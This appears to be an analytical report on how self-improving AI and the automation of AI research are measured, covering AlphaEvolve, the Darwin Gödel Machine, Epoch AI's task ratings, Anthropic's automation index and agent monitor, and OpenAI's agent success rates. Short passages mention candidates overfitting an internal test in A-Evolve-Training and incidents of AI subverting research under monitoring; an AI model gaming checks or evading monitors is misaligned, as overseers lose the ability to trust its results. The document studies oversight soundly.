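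AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips. The chip's designers checked the change, and other design tools later found the same saving independently. AlphaEvolve sped up part of the code that runs a large language model by 32%, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

These checks place AlphaEvolve on two levels. Its search is bounded, since it devises and tests edits by itself against a measure that people wrote. Its changes to Google's production systems are assisted, because people decide what to install. People also do much of the work before the search starts. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring that would guide it towards valid solutions.

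The kernel result shows how slowly such a loop might compound. If "23% faster" means that the kernel runs at 1.23 times its old speed, its running time fell by about 19%. For that to cut total training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the total, so even eliminating its running time would save only about 5%. If every round of improvement cut training time by 1%, halving it would take 69 rounds, or about 17 years at one round every three months. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as moderate and the feedback loops as lasting months.

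Gains on less heavily tuned code can be much larger. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an account of the system's first year in use, reports that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google now uses AlphaEvolve regularly in designing its next AI chips. The system also found better rules for managing cached data in two days, work that had taken people months. None of this changes AlphaEvolve's level, because using it more often doesn't affect who sets the measure or who installs the result.

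### Agents that edit their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own program. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which would change its code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with testing.

The system starts with one simple agent, a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy then takes a coding test. A copy that still works and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

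After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of at most 200 tasks from SWE-bench, a test of fixing real faults in open-source software. The first agent solved 20.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on 50 tasks, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full test. The smaller gain is probably more accurate, because choosing the agent with the best score on a small sample favors agents that got lucky. The same effect may have inflated the SWE-bench score.

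The useful changes were fairly ordinary. The agent learned to view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file, to make several attempts at a task, and to have another language model choose the best attempt. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

The system could not change the language model's weights or how it chose parents and kept the archive. People chose the tests, confined each agent to an isolated environment with a time limit, and monitored the changes. The system is therefore bounded, and its changes are narrow in scope.

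Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of recursion. In one comparison, the original agent made every change, and the later agents made none. The gains soon tapered off, and the full system overtook this version. This is good evidence that the later agents were better at making improvements, but the computing budgets may not have matched, since an agent that makes several attempts at each task probably uses more computing per round.

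The design assumes that an agent that scores better on coding tests will also be better at improving itself. The winning line of agents on SWE-bench doesn't fit that assumption perfectly, because it twice passed through an agent that scored below its parent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of the later designs in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), bases its search on how productive a whole line of descent is, which seems a better guide to an agent's ability to produce good successors.

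*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents, a 2026 system, can edit the procedure by which it modifies itself, and that the resulting gains extend across several fields. Its predecessors could not edit that procedure. The paper calls such systems "fully open-ended", but on the five-level scale, an editable procedure removes only one limit. Hyperagents is still bounded if people choose its tasks and scoring, or prevent it from changing any other part of itself.

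### Research agents at Anthropic

A group of research agents built on Anthropic's Claude models had the broadest assignment. Researchers asked them to work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is an open problem in AI safety. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings with one another. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the project, whose results the company published in April 2026.

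The researchers measured how much of the gap each method closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80, a method that reached 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of roughly $18,000, or about $22.50 an hour. If the two people worked 40 hours each, the agents had ten times as many hours, so the result doesn't compare their skill over equal time.

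People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment within those limits, so the agents' research was bounded. It is less clear whether the research was self-improvement, because the agents didn't alter themselves and their method did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. The research therefore covered the middle steps of the improvement task but not adoption. If engineers later decided to use such a method to train a new Claude, that adoption would be assisted.

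### Is programmatic really above assisted?

| System | What it changes | Measure of success, set by people | What people still do | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture search | The layout of another network | Accuracy on held-back data | Write the options and the search | Programmatic |
| AlphaZero | Its network's weights | Winning the game | Write the search and training procedures | Programmatic |
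| STOP | Its improvement program | Quality of solutions to other tasks | Choose the tasks and the model | Bounded |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs, including some that train Gemini | The user's evaluation function | Define the problem, check and install the results | Bounded search, assisted adoption |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code around its language model | Scores on coding tests | Set the tests and the search rules, monitor changes | Bounded |
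| Anthropic's research agents | Methods for training other models | Share of the gap recovered | Choose the problem, decide on adoption | Bounded research |

The table omits Anthropic's ordinary coding agents. Claude now writes most of the company's new code, but engineers direct and review the work, so the level is assisted. These agents can exercise considerable judgement. In one case, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Yet this agent ranks lower on the scale than architecture search, which can only try designs from a list.

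The best defence of that order is that the scale grades systems by their role, not by capabilities such as judgement. An engineer can reject Claude's fix before it enters the company's code, but nobody can reject a design before the search program tries it. J3016 likewise puts a shuttle on a fenced course above a sophisticated motorway assistant, because only the assistant has a driver supervising it.

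The best objection is that people also approve the changes in programmatic improvement, but in advance. The people who chose the five types of layer accepted all 9.8 million designs, because every design had to be a network built from those types. A coding agent's reviewer has to judge each unforeseen proposal in whatever time is available. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can read it, and already has another copy of Claude check every proposed change. A tired reviewer at the assisted level may therefore have less control than someone who chose a short list of layer types.

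Approval in advance also has a weakness, because the approver can know more about the method than about its outcome. AlphaZero's designers knew exactly how training would adjust the network, but they could not have predicted its moves.

I.e., two separate properties are at work: whether a person approves each change, and whether people fixed the options beforehand.

| | People fixed the options | System devises the options |
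|---|---|---|
| Person approves each change | Assisted | Assisted |
| Nobody approves each change | Programmatic | Bounded |

A coding agent whose changes need human approval becomes bounded if its developers remove the approval step, and architecture search becomes bounded if its designers let the program invent new kinds of layer. Bounded therefore ranks above both assisted and programmatic, but the table gives no reason to rank programmatic above assisted. It would be more accurate to show the levels as a path that splits into assisted and programmatic after manual and joins again at bounded.

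### Does changing the scaffold count?

The Darwin Gödel Machine changed its scaffold but not its language model. The scaffold is everything around a model that turns it into an agent, such as its instructions, tools, memory and the code that decides when to stop. AlphaZero changed only its weights, leaving the program around them fixed. Most people would accept that AlphaZero improved itself, so it isn't obvious why changing the scaffold shouldn't count as self-improvement.

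Zhang and colleagues tested their original and evolved scaffolds with other models, and the results help separate the two halves. The figures are percentages of SWE-bench tasks solved.

| Language model | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used in the run | 20.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 | 40.5 |

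Switching from Claude 3.5 to the newer Claude 3.7 did not raise the score with the original scaffold, but changing the scaffold more than doubled it with either model. This is the strongest case for counting the scaffold as part of the self, because the whole agent solves the tasks and much of its ability was in the code it rewrote. The scaffold changes also last beyond a single task, as Zhou and colleagues require.

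The same table also supports the opposite view. A scaffold that works with three different models looks more like a good set of tools than part of any one model. The model supplied the reasoning behind every proposed change, and it did not change during the run. Zhang and colleagues accept that the underlying model limits what their system can achieve. Later progress on SWE-bench also supports this view, though less clearly because scaffolds have improved too. According to Anthropic, by mid-2026 models' scores on the benchmark had risen from low single digits to nearly full marks in two years.

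The argument is partly about what "system" refers to. The agent improved itself but the language model did not, so a report should say which one it means. This also matters for forecasts, because someone who expects gains to compound for years needs to know whether the language model, which does the reasoning, can improve or only the parts that help it work.

### Does a successor count?

A model that helps train the next model does not itself improve. The new model has different weights and may behave differently, and the old one might be retired the day its successor arrives. On this view, it is the company that improves, and the company also supplies the engineers, data and chips. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* makes a similar distinction when it describes gains from automated research as compounding "across systems, not within one".

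But a strict rule against successors would exclude systems that almost everyone regards as self-improving. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each change creates a new agent and leaves the parent unchanged in the archive, so the first agent would still score 20.0% if someone tested it again. Because software is easy to copy, whether a program overwrites itself or writes an improved copy is a minor engineering decision. If the rule depended on that decision, developers could avoid the label by saving the improved program as a new file.

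A strict rule that excluded successors would also leave out recursive self-improvement, the kind of improvement that worries people most. Anthropic defines it as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its successor.

Including them requires a way to tell a system's successor from other AIs it improves. AlphaEvolve sped up the training of both Gemini and a model at Klarna, but only Gemini seems a plausible successor. One test is whether the new system is used to carry out the next round of improvement. This is better than checking for a shared name or developer, since companies can rename their products. Gemini passes if Google uses the new version inside AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues found works better with stronger language models. Klarna's model fails because it has no part in AlphaEvolve's next search.

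Under this test, architecture search counts as self-improvement only if the networks it designs run later searches. The work of Anthropic's research agents counts only if their method helps to train a model that then does such research. The 1% cut in Gemini's training time makes the next model cheaper to train, but no better at improving programs unless Google spends the savings on making it more capable.

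### Has any system reached the general level?

None of these systems can improve every part of itself without people. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its model or its search rules, AlphaEvolve needs a user to supply an evaluation function, and Anthropic's research agents worked on a problem that people chose. Anthropic writes "We are not there yet" about a system that could build its own successor alone.

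All of these systems are limited by a measure of success that people set. At least one 2026 design, the Red Queen Gödel Machine described by Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, loosens this limit by revising its evaluators along with its agents, in separate periods so that the target doesn't move all the time. That brings it closer to the general level than a system with a fixed test, but the controls on when and how the evaluators may change also limit it.

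Few of the 1,250 papers surveyed in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describe systems that generate, validate and apply their own improvements without human review. The survey covers only published work, and AI companies may not publish their most advanced systems, so it could miss a general system inside a company. Anthropic's account of its own research does not suggest that Anthropic has one.

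## Rating how much AI research is done by AI

A self-improvement level describes one system. An AI company carries out thousands of research tasks at once, and AI may do almost all of one and none of another, so no single level fits the whole company. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, has therefore proposed rating each task separately, and Anthropic has begun to publish figures about its own research on the same scale.

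### Epoch AI's list of tasks

People who forecast when AI will take over AI research often extrapolate trends that are easy to plot, such as growth in computing power or in the length of programming tasks that models can finish. Those trends leave out much of a researcher's job, such as coordinating five projects with no clear test of success. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes listing every part of the job, so that forecasters can see which parts a rising benchmark score covers.

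Economists use O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations, to estimate how much work AI might affect. Its task descriptions are too broad to measure how much AI research is done by AI. The first task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which describes nearly everything an AI engineer does.

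Epoch AI's own list has more than sixty tasks in six categories, which follow the stages of the research cycle. Its researchers split a task whenever AI could plausibly take over its parts at very different times. They also tried to divide tasks more finely when they require "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI will do at them.

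The fourth category, "Run", shows the level of detail. It takes in something like a finished benchmark with its supporting software and puts out a set of results. It has three subcategories:

- monitoring runs, which means watching training and evaluation while they are in progress, catching problems and restoring a run that has gone wrong;
- operating hardware, which means keeping large clusters of chips healthy, busy and quick to recover;
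- keeping the models that serve the public stable and fast.

Each subcategory contains several tasks, and each task has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

| Rating | What AI contributes | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | An occasional convenience, such as looking something up or polishing a write-up | The same work in the same way as before |
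| 2 | A real gain in speed or quality on parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review all of it |
| 3 | Large pieces of the task | Direct closely, make the decisions and join the pieces |
| 4 | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the results |
| 5 | The whole task | Little or nothing |

A person still approves the results at a rating of 4 on Epoch AI's rubric, so ratings from 1 to 4 all count as assisted improvement on the five-level scale. The rubric therefore makes distinctions within a single level of that scale, and nearly all the change in 2026 has taken place within that level.

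Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective" and asks readers for corrections. It also warns that the list follows the way people work now. AI systems that can inform one another in some other way may never need to write memos summarising their findings, so a memo-writing task that stayed at 2 would make automation look less complete than it was. More worryingly, if AI systems improved models by a method that no human laboratory uses, none of the sixty-odd ratings would reflect it.

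The June ratings are already old for this field. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists ten pieces published between 4 November and 3 December 2026, and none of them rates the tasks again. One reports a test of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None of the models met the institute's standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of general capability.

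### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic applied the scale to its own work. Its paper *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three measures for the public to follow: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first measure, the R&D Automation Index, uses Epoch AI's ratings, labeled as Automation Levels AL0 to AL5.

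The index relies on work records, including Slack messages and other internal documents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* One of Anthropic's own models rates the work. In August, Claude was at AL4 for 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. By subtraction, over 64% was at exactly AL3 and less than 10% was at AL2 or below.

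The zero at AL5 may be partly due to a strict definition. Epoch AI gives a task a 5 if AI does it from end to end with little or no human involvement, so an agent that watched a training run overnight and repaired it could earn a 5 for monitoring. In Anthropic's version, as Mint describes it, an AL5 system would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without people. This is close to the whole improvement task, so an agent that only watched training runs would not qualify, even if it needed no help.

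According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic concedes that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI-made work is risky. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary, says an outside check of the index would require a common method and validation of the rating model by a third party or another company's model.

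Some arithmetic shows how much the rater could matter. Let *t* be the true share of work at AL4, *a* the fraction of that work which the rater marks too low, and *b* the fraction of all other work which it wrongly marks as AL4. The reported share is then

*t*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *t*)*b*.

If *a* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.10, a true share of about 19% produces a reported share of 26%. But the same rater would have reported at least about 10% in February, even if Claude had led nothing. Anthropic reported less than 1% that month, so a constant bias towards high ratings can't explain the rise.

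A growing bias in the ratings could explain part of the increase. In February much of the work may have been so plainly below AL4 that no rater would have misjudged it, but by August most of it was at AL3, just one level below, where mistakes are easier to make. The records may have changed too. Agents log what they do, but a researcher may think of the decisive experiment and never write the idea down. As agents produce more of the written record, their part in the work will seem larger. People who did the work could settle this by rating a random sample of it without seeing the model's ratings.

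Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them about as much access as its internal risk teams have. Other laboratories could publish the same index, but until they share a method, the difference between 26% at one company and 40% at another might only reflect differences in how they keep records.

### What an average would hide

Anthropic reports shares rather than an average, which is right because the levels are only ranks. An average would also hide where work is held up. A laboratory with ten equally long tasks at AL3 has the same average as one with five at AL1 and five at AL5, even though work is held up in different places.

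In the first laboratory, people direct every task, so their attention limits the speed of all ten, and a somewhat better model would speed up each one a little. In the second, five tasks take almost no human time and the other five take as long as ever. Improving the AI on the five automated tasks gains nothing, and the laboratory can't go more than twice as fast until somebody automates at least part of the rest. The risks also differ, because a person is close by to notice mistakes in the first laboratory, while nobody watches half the work in the second.

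The two shares that Anthropic publishes would distinguish these two laboratories, because none of the first one's work is at AL4 or above and half of the second one's is. Anthropic's own average must lie between 2.96 and 3.26, however the work below AL3 is rated. A reader who knew only that Anthropic averaged "about 3" couldn't tell whether AI led a quarter of the work or none of it.

Benjamin Todd, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would be leading internal research by mid-2027 and that research might plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. The February and August figures alone can't support a precise forecast. A straight line through them puts the share of work at AL4 at about 51% in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve, in which the odds of a task being at AL4 multiply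 by the same factor every six months, puts it at 92% or more. Neither projection covers AL5, where the share has been zero, so Claude could come to lead all of the work while people still approved every result.

### From shares of work to speed

A quarter of the work sounds like a large gain in speed. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives a ceiling. If a fraction *p* of a job's time goes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

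1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*].

If AI did 26% of the work instantly (*p* = 0.26, with *s* unlimited) and nothing else changed, research would go at most 35% faster, since 1/0.74 is about 1.35. If the AI were ten times faster than people (*s* = 10), research would go about 31% faster.

That ceiling applies to a share of time, though, and Anthropic's 26% may not be one. Suppose a laboratory has 100 tasks, of which 26 are at AL4. If each of those 26 used to take one hour and each of the others took ten, the AL4 tasks made up 26 hours out of 766, and doing them instantly would speed up the whole by 3.5%. If the AL4 tasks took ten hours each and the others took one, they made up 260 hours out of 334, and doing them instantly would make the whole 4.5 times as fast. Even a share of labour hours wouldn't be enough to calculate the speedup, because some tasks run side by side and others wait for chips.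 Finishing a report in a minute saves little time overall if the next step is a three-week training run.

AL4 work still takes time because people supervise and approve it. Anthropic expected review to become a bottleneck for its code, and it already has. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company recognised this as a textbook case of Amdahl's law. Hypothetically, if a change took six hours to write and four to review, writing it ten times faster would cut the total from 10 hours to 4.6, and review would take up 87% of that time.

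The calculation's largest omission is that AL3 work also goes faster. If the reported shares were shares of time, and AL4 work took no time while AL3 work went twice as fast, the work as a whole would speed up by a factor of about 2.4, which may be closer to what is happening. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For it, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data and interviewed staff over 11 weeks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, with 1.3 and 3 times both plausible. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. If the pace doubled, AI's contribution would amount to a 1.8-fold speed-up, well above the 1.35 that the AL4 share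 alone would seem to permit. Staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance, not fully autonomous contributions.

If that is right, someone watching only for autonomous research would have missed most of the acceleration. METR (2026) had already made a related objection in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, saying that the company's argument did not account for how much research might speed up before full automation. METR also thought that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed.

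Staff gave higher estimates in later polls. In October they estimated that Anthropic's latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had put little effort into them and because speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company by as much. The two figures can still be reconciled, because by Amdahl's law a twelvefold gain on 55% of the work and none on the rest would roughly double the overall pace.

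METR's own estimate has two weaknesses. It measures tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving fastest, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. It also reports that METR thinks Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration, so the redactions don't seem to have made METR's verdict favorable to the company.

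### OpenAI's intern and researcher

OpenAI has named its milestones after jobs, first an automated research "intern" and then an automated AI researcher. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* described the plan as hundreds of thousands of such interns, followed by a fully automated workforce. In September 2026 OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached the first milestone, which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that OpenAI is aiming for the second by March 2028.

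The job titles are easy to understand, but they combine capability with autonomy. If a system excelled at month-long projects but people chose every project, it would be more capable than the intern but no more independent, and it isn't obvious which title it should have. The intern would probably get a 3 or a 4 on Epoch AI's scale, depending on how closely people direct it.

OpenAI also publishes success rates, which are more informative. The November update of its *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete research tasks on their own. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The kind of work matters at least as much as the length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems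 that serve models. Monitoring and launching both belong to Epoch AI's "Run" category, so a single rating for that category would hide the 44-point gap between them.

OpenAI's 46% success rate for agents working "on their own" is compatible with Anthropic's share of zero at AL5, because the first figure is the share of attempts that worked and the second describes who has which role. If an agent succeeds four times in five, somebody still needs to check all five results, because nobody knows beforehand which one is wrong. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

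The cost of checking determines how much such an agent is worth. Suppose a task takes a person *T* hours, a check takes *c* hours, and the agent succeeds with probability *q*. If the person does the task herself whenever the agent fails, she spends on average

*c* + (1 − *q*)*T*

hours. For a three-hour task with a half-hour check, that is 2.81 hours at the March rate of 23%, a saving of 6%. At the October rate of 46% it is 2.12 hours, a saving of 29%. Doubling the success rate therefore made the agent almost five times as useful in this example. Below a rate of 17% it would have cost more time than it saved. The sum assumes that a failed attempt leaves nothing worth keeping and that the check catches every failure, and neither will always be true.

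*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account, reports OpenAI's caveat that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. Such a change could have a large effect on the success rate. At the October rates, an agent with half its tasks in monitoring and half in serving code would succeed 52% of the time. If users shifted the mix to three-quarters monitoring, its success rate would rise to about 66% with no change in the agent. Rating the same set of tasks every month would remove this effect, but the set would gradually stop resembling the work people do.

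In the same account, researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although models helped to carry them out. In pre-training, some said they had developed solutions with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with important ideas. These are recollections by people with a stake in the answer, but they suggest that choosing what to try is less automated than the rest of the job. An independent experiment also suggests this. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' human authors reviewed the results and rejected both outright. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them based on poor or synthetic data and finished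 with more than half their budget for model use unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were judging.

### Measuring the consequences

None of these ratings shows whether people still understand the research that AI does. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, proposes 14 metrics that cover the effects of automation as well as its extent. It recommends that companies use several together, because each one can change for reasons unrelated to automation. The reasons in the last column below are examples.

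| Metric | What it could show | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | How much faster people think they work | Enthusiasm for a new tool |
| Researcher time allocation | Which duties people have given up | A reorganisation |
| Researcher headcount | Whether AI replaces people | Growth or a shortage of money |
| Capital share of research spending | A shift from wages to computing | Dearer chips |
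| AI permission lists | What agents may do without asking | Permissions that nobody uses |

OpenAI's figures give an idea of what the capital share might measure. In October, the median researcher there used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000 a day, or $5.75 million a year. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price to run its own models, but these sums are already comparable to what companies spend on people.

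Heavy use of agents doesn't guarantee faster progress. According to the Russian account, the work done by agents at OpenAI rose from half a working day per researcher per day to 5.7 working days, about 11 times as much. Its models gained 16.4 points a year on an internal version of Epoch AI's capability index from August 2025, against the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the field since late 2024. The comparison is rough because the periods and the versions of the index differ, but it shows nothing close to an elevenfold gain. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* makes a case for tracking output directly, by measuring how well each new model predicts text it hasn't seen. On OpenAI's main test, the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. This measure is hard to inflate by running more agents, but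 it can't separate AI's contribution to the progress from that of people or larger computers.

Chan and colleagues' most distinctive idea is the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can narrow the gap, because it frees researchers' time for checking and agents leave fuller logs than people do. It can also widen the gap by producing more code and experiments to check, and researchers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. To track the gap, companies could examine errors that got through review, count incidents in which AI subverted the research, and record how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. If AI took part in more of these decisions while defects also rose, that would be a bad sign even if neither increase looked alarming alone.

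Anthropic's second measurement partly addresses this. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's busiest internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked their actions beforehand and blocked one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 of the month's billion decisions. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. The share of known misbehaviour that the monitor detects would help most in distinguishing the two, and PyTorchKR includes it in its list of outside checks.

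For now, outsiders depend on what companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this information "patchy". Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive metrics, such as how companies divide their computing power, and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they would also hide whether one company had moved far ahead.

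## Can a system be graded by its autonomy?

The case for grading AI systems by their autonomy rests on five premises:

- autonomy lies on one line, running from less to more;
- the grade belongs to the system itself, however people deploy it;
- developers can state in advance the domain in which the system will work;
- the person named as supervisor is able to supervise;
- somebody outside the company can check the grade.

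All five are at least plausible for a motorway feature, which does one job on one kind of road, although the handover problem at Level 3 already casts some doubt on the one about the supervisor. Each is less plausible for self-improving AI.

### One line or two axes?

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, the July 2026 survey of 1,250 papers, sorts systems along two axes. The first is what the system improves, which can be its behaviour while people use it, its weights through further training, the evaluator that defines "better", or the research process itself. The second is how closed the loop is, meaning who validates an improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite judges the changes, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies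 its own improvements without human review.

The survey's grid has three rows, ordered by closure, and four unordered columns for what is being improved. Improving an evaluator, for example, ranks neither above nor below improving a set of weights. A single grade for autonomy shows a system's level of closure but not what is being improved.

Grading by autonomy produces some odd rankings. A language model that rereads and revises its own answer, with nobody checking, runs a closed loop. AlphaEvolve has people on the loop, because Google's engineers test its programs and decide what to install. The self-revising model therefore ranks above AlphaEvolve, although AlphaEvolve has made Google's own AI cheaper to train, while the self-revising model's gains vanish when the conversation ends and may not exist at all. In an experiment that the survey cites, models from three providers criticised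 and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside information, and the amount of change from one round to the next fell by 55%. A single outside check in the third round led the models to make larger changes again.

Self-critique could be excluded from self-improvement, since Zhou and colleagues require a change to outlast the task, but a single scale has the same problem with changes that do last. Some agents write down procedures, or "skills", and keep them for later tasks. On a benchmark called SkillsBench, skills written by people raised success rates by 16.2 points, while skills written by language models produced no measurable gain. An agent that saved its own skills without a reviewer would be making lasting changes in a closed loop, so it would still rank above AlphaEvolve despite making no measurable gain.

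The better reply is that the line ranks only independence, and the self-critic really is more independent than AlphaEvolve. This is consistent, but the grade then doesn't show how far self-improvement has come, which is much of what people want from it. Developers have sometimes made progress by reducing autonomy, as when they replaced unaided self-critique with outside checks, a change the survey describes as "a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability".

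Closed loops can also achieve a lot. A system called A-Evolve-Training ran all the post-training (the later stages of training, which shape how a model behaves) of a 30-billion-parameter model for four rounds over several weeks, without human intervention. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and came 8th of about 4,000. Partway through, candidates kept setting records on its internal test without improving on the external one, so the system changed its search to penalize high internal scores. People had set its objective and the space it could search, so it is classed as bounded on the five-level scale. If graded on closure alone, however, it gets the same grade as the model that rereads its own answers.

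Splitting autonomy in two doesn't guarantee a usable scale either. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) grades the degree of supervision separately from autonomy as a capability. For the capability, it adopts six levels built from five yes-or-no properties, such as whether the system learns during operation and whether a supervisor can see how it arrives at its outputs. These properties allow 32 combinations, and 26 of them have no level. Every level above the second requires transparency, so there is no level for an adaptable system whose workings nobody can follow, which probably describes most agents that run on language models.

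A single scale is enough to show who validates a system's changes. A grade meant to show more should also state what the system changes. One limitation acknowledged in the survey is that both axes take the system's objective as given, so neither shows whether that objective is still worth pursuing.

### System or deployment?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works in one turn. A turn lasts from when the agent starts until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts it. From late September 2025 to early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed at around 45 seconds.

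The length of turns rose smoothly, even though Anthropic released new models during those months. Anthropic reasons that if autonomy depended only on the model, turn length should have jumped at each release. Users probably came to trust the agent and gave it bigger tasks, while the product around the model improved. Anthropic concludes that autonomy is "an emergent characteristic of a deployment", shaped by the model, the user and the product.

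The smoothness is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic plotted a seven-day rolling average, and users don't all switch to a new model on the day it comes out, so some real jumps would look like slopes. Turn length is also a rough measure of autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a faster model finishes sooner without being any less independent. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, which is arguably better evidence because the models had presumably not become less capable. Anthropic suggests this happened because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

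Benchmarks suggest that Claude is capable of much more than this use. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic sees a "deployment overhang", in which models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Its own staff's experience supports this. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue nearly the opposite, that agents manage much shorter tasks there than the benchmarks suggest because real work is messier. Whether the limit comes from users, as Anthropic thinks, or from the work, as Naam thinks, a test of the model alone would give the wrong idea of how independently it works.

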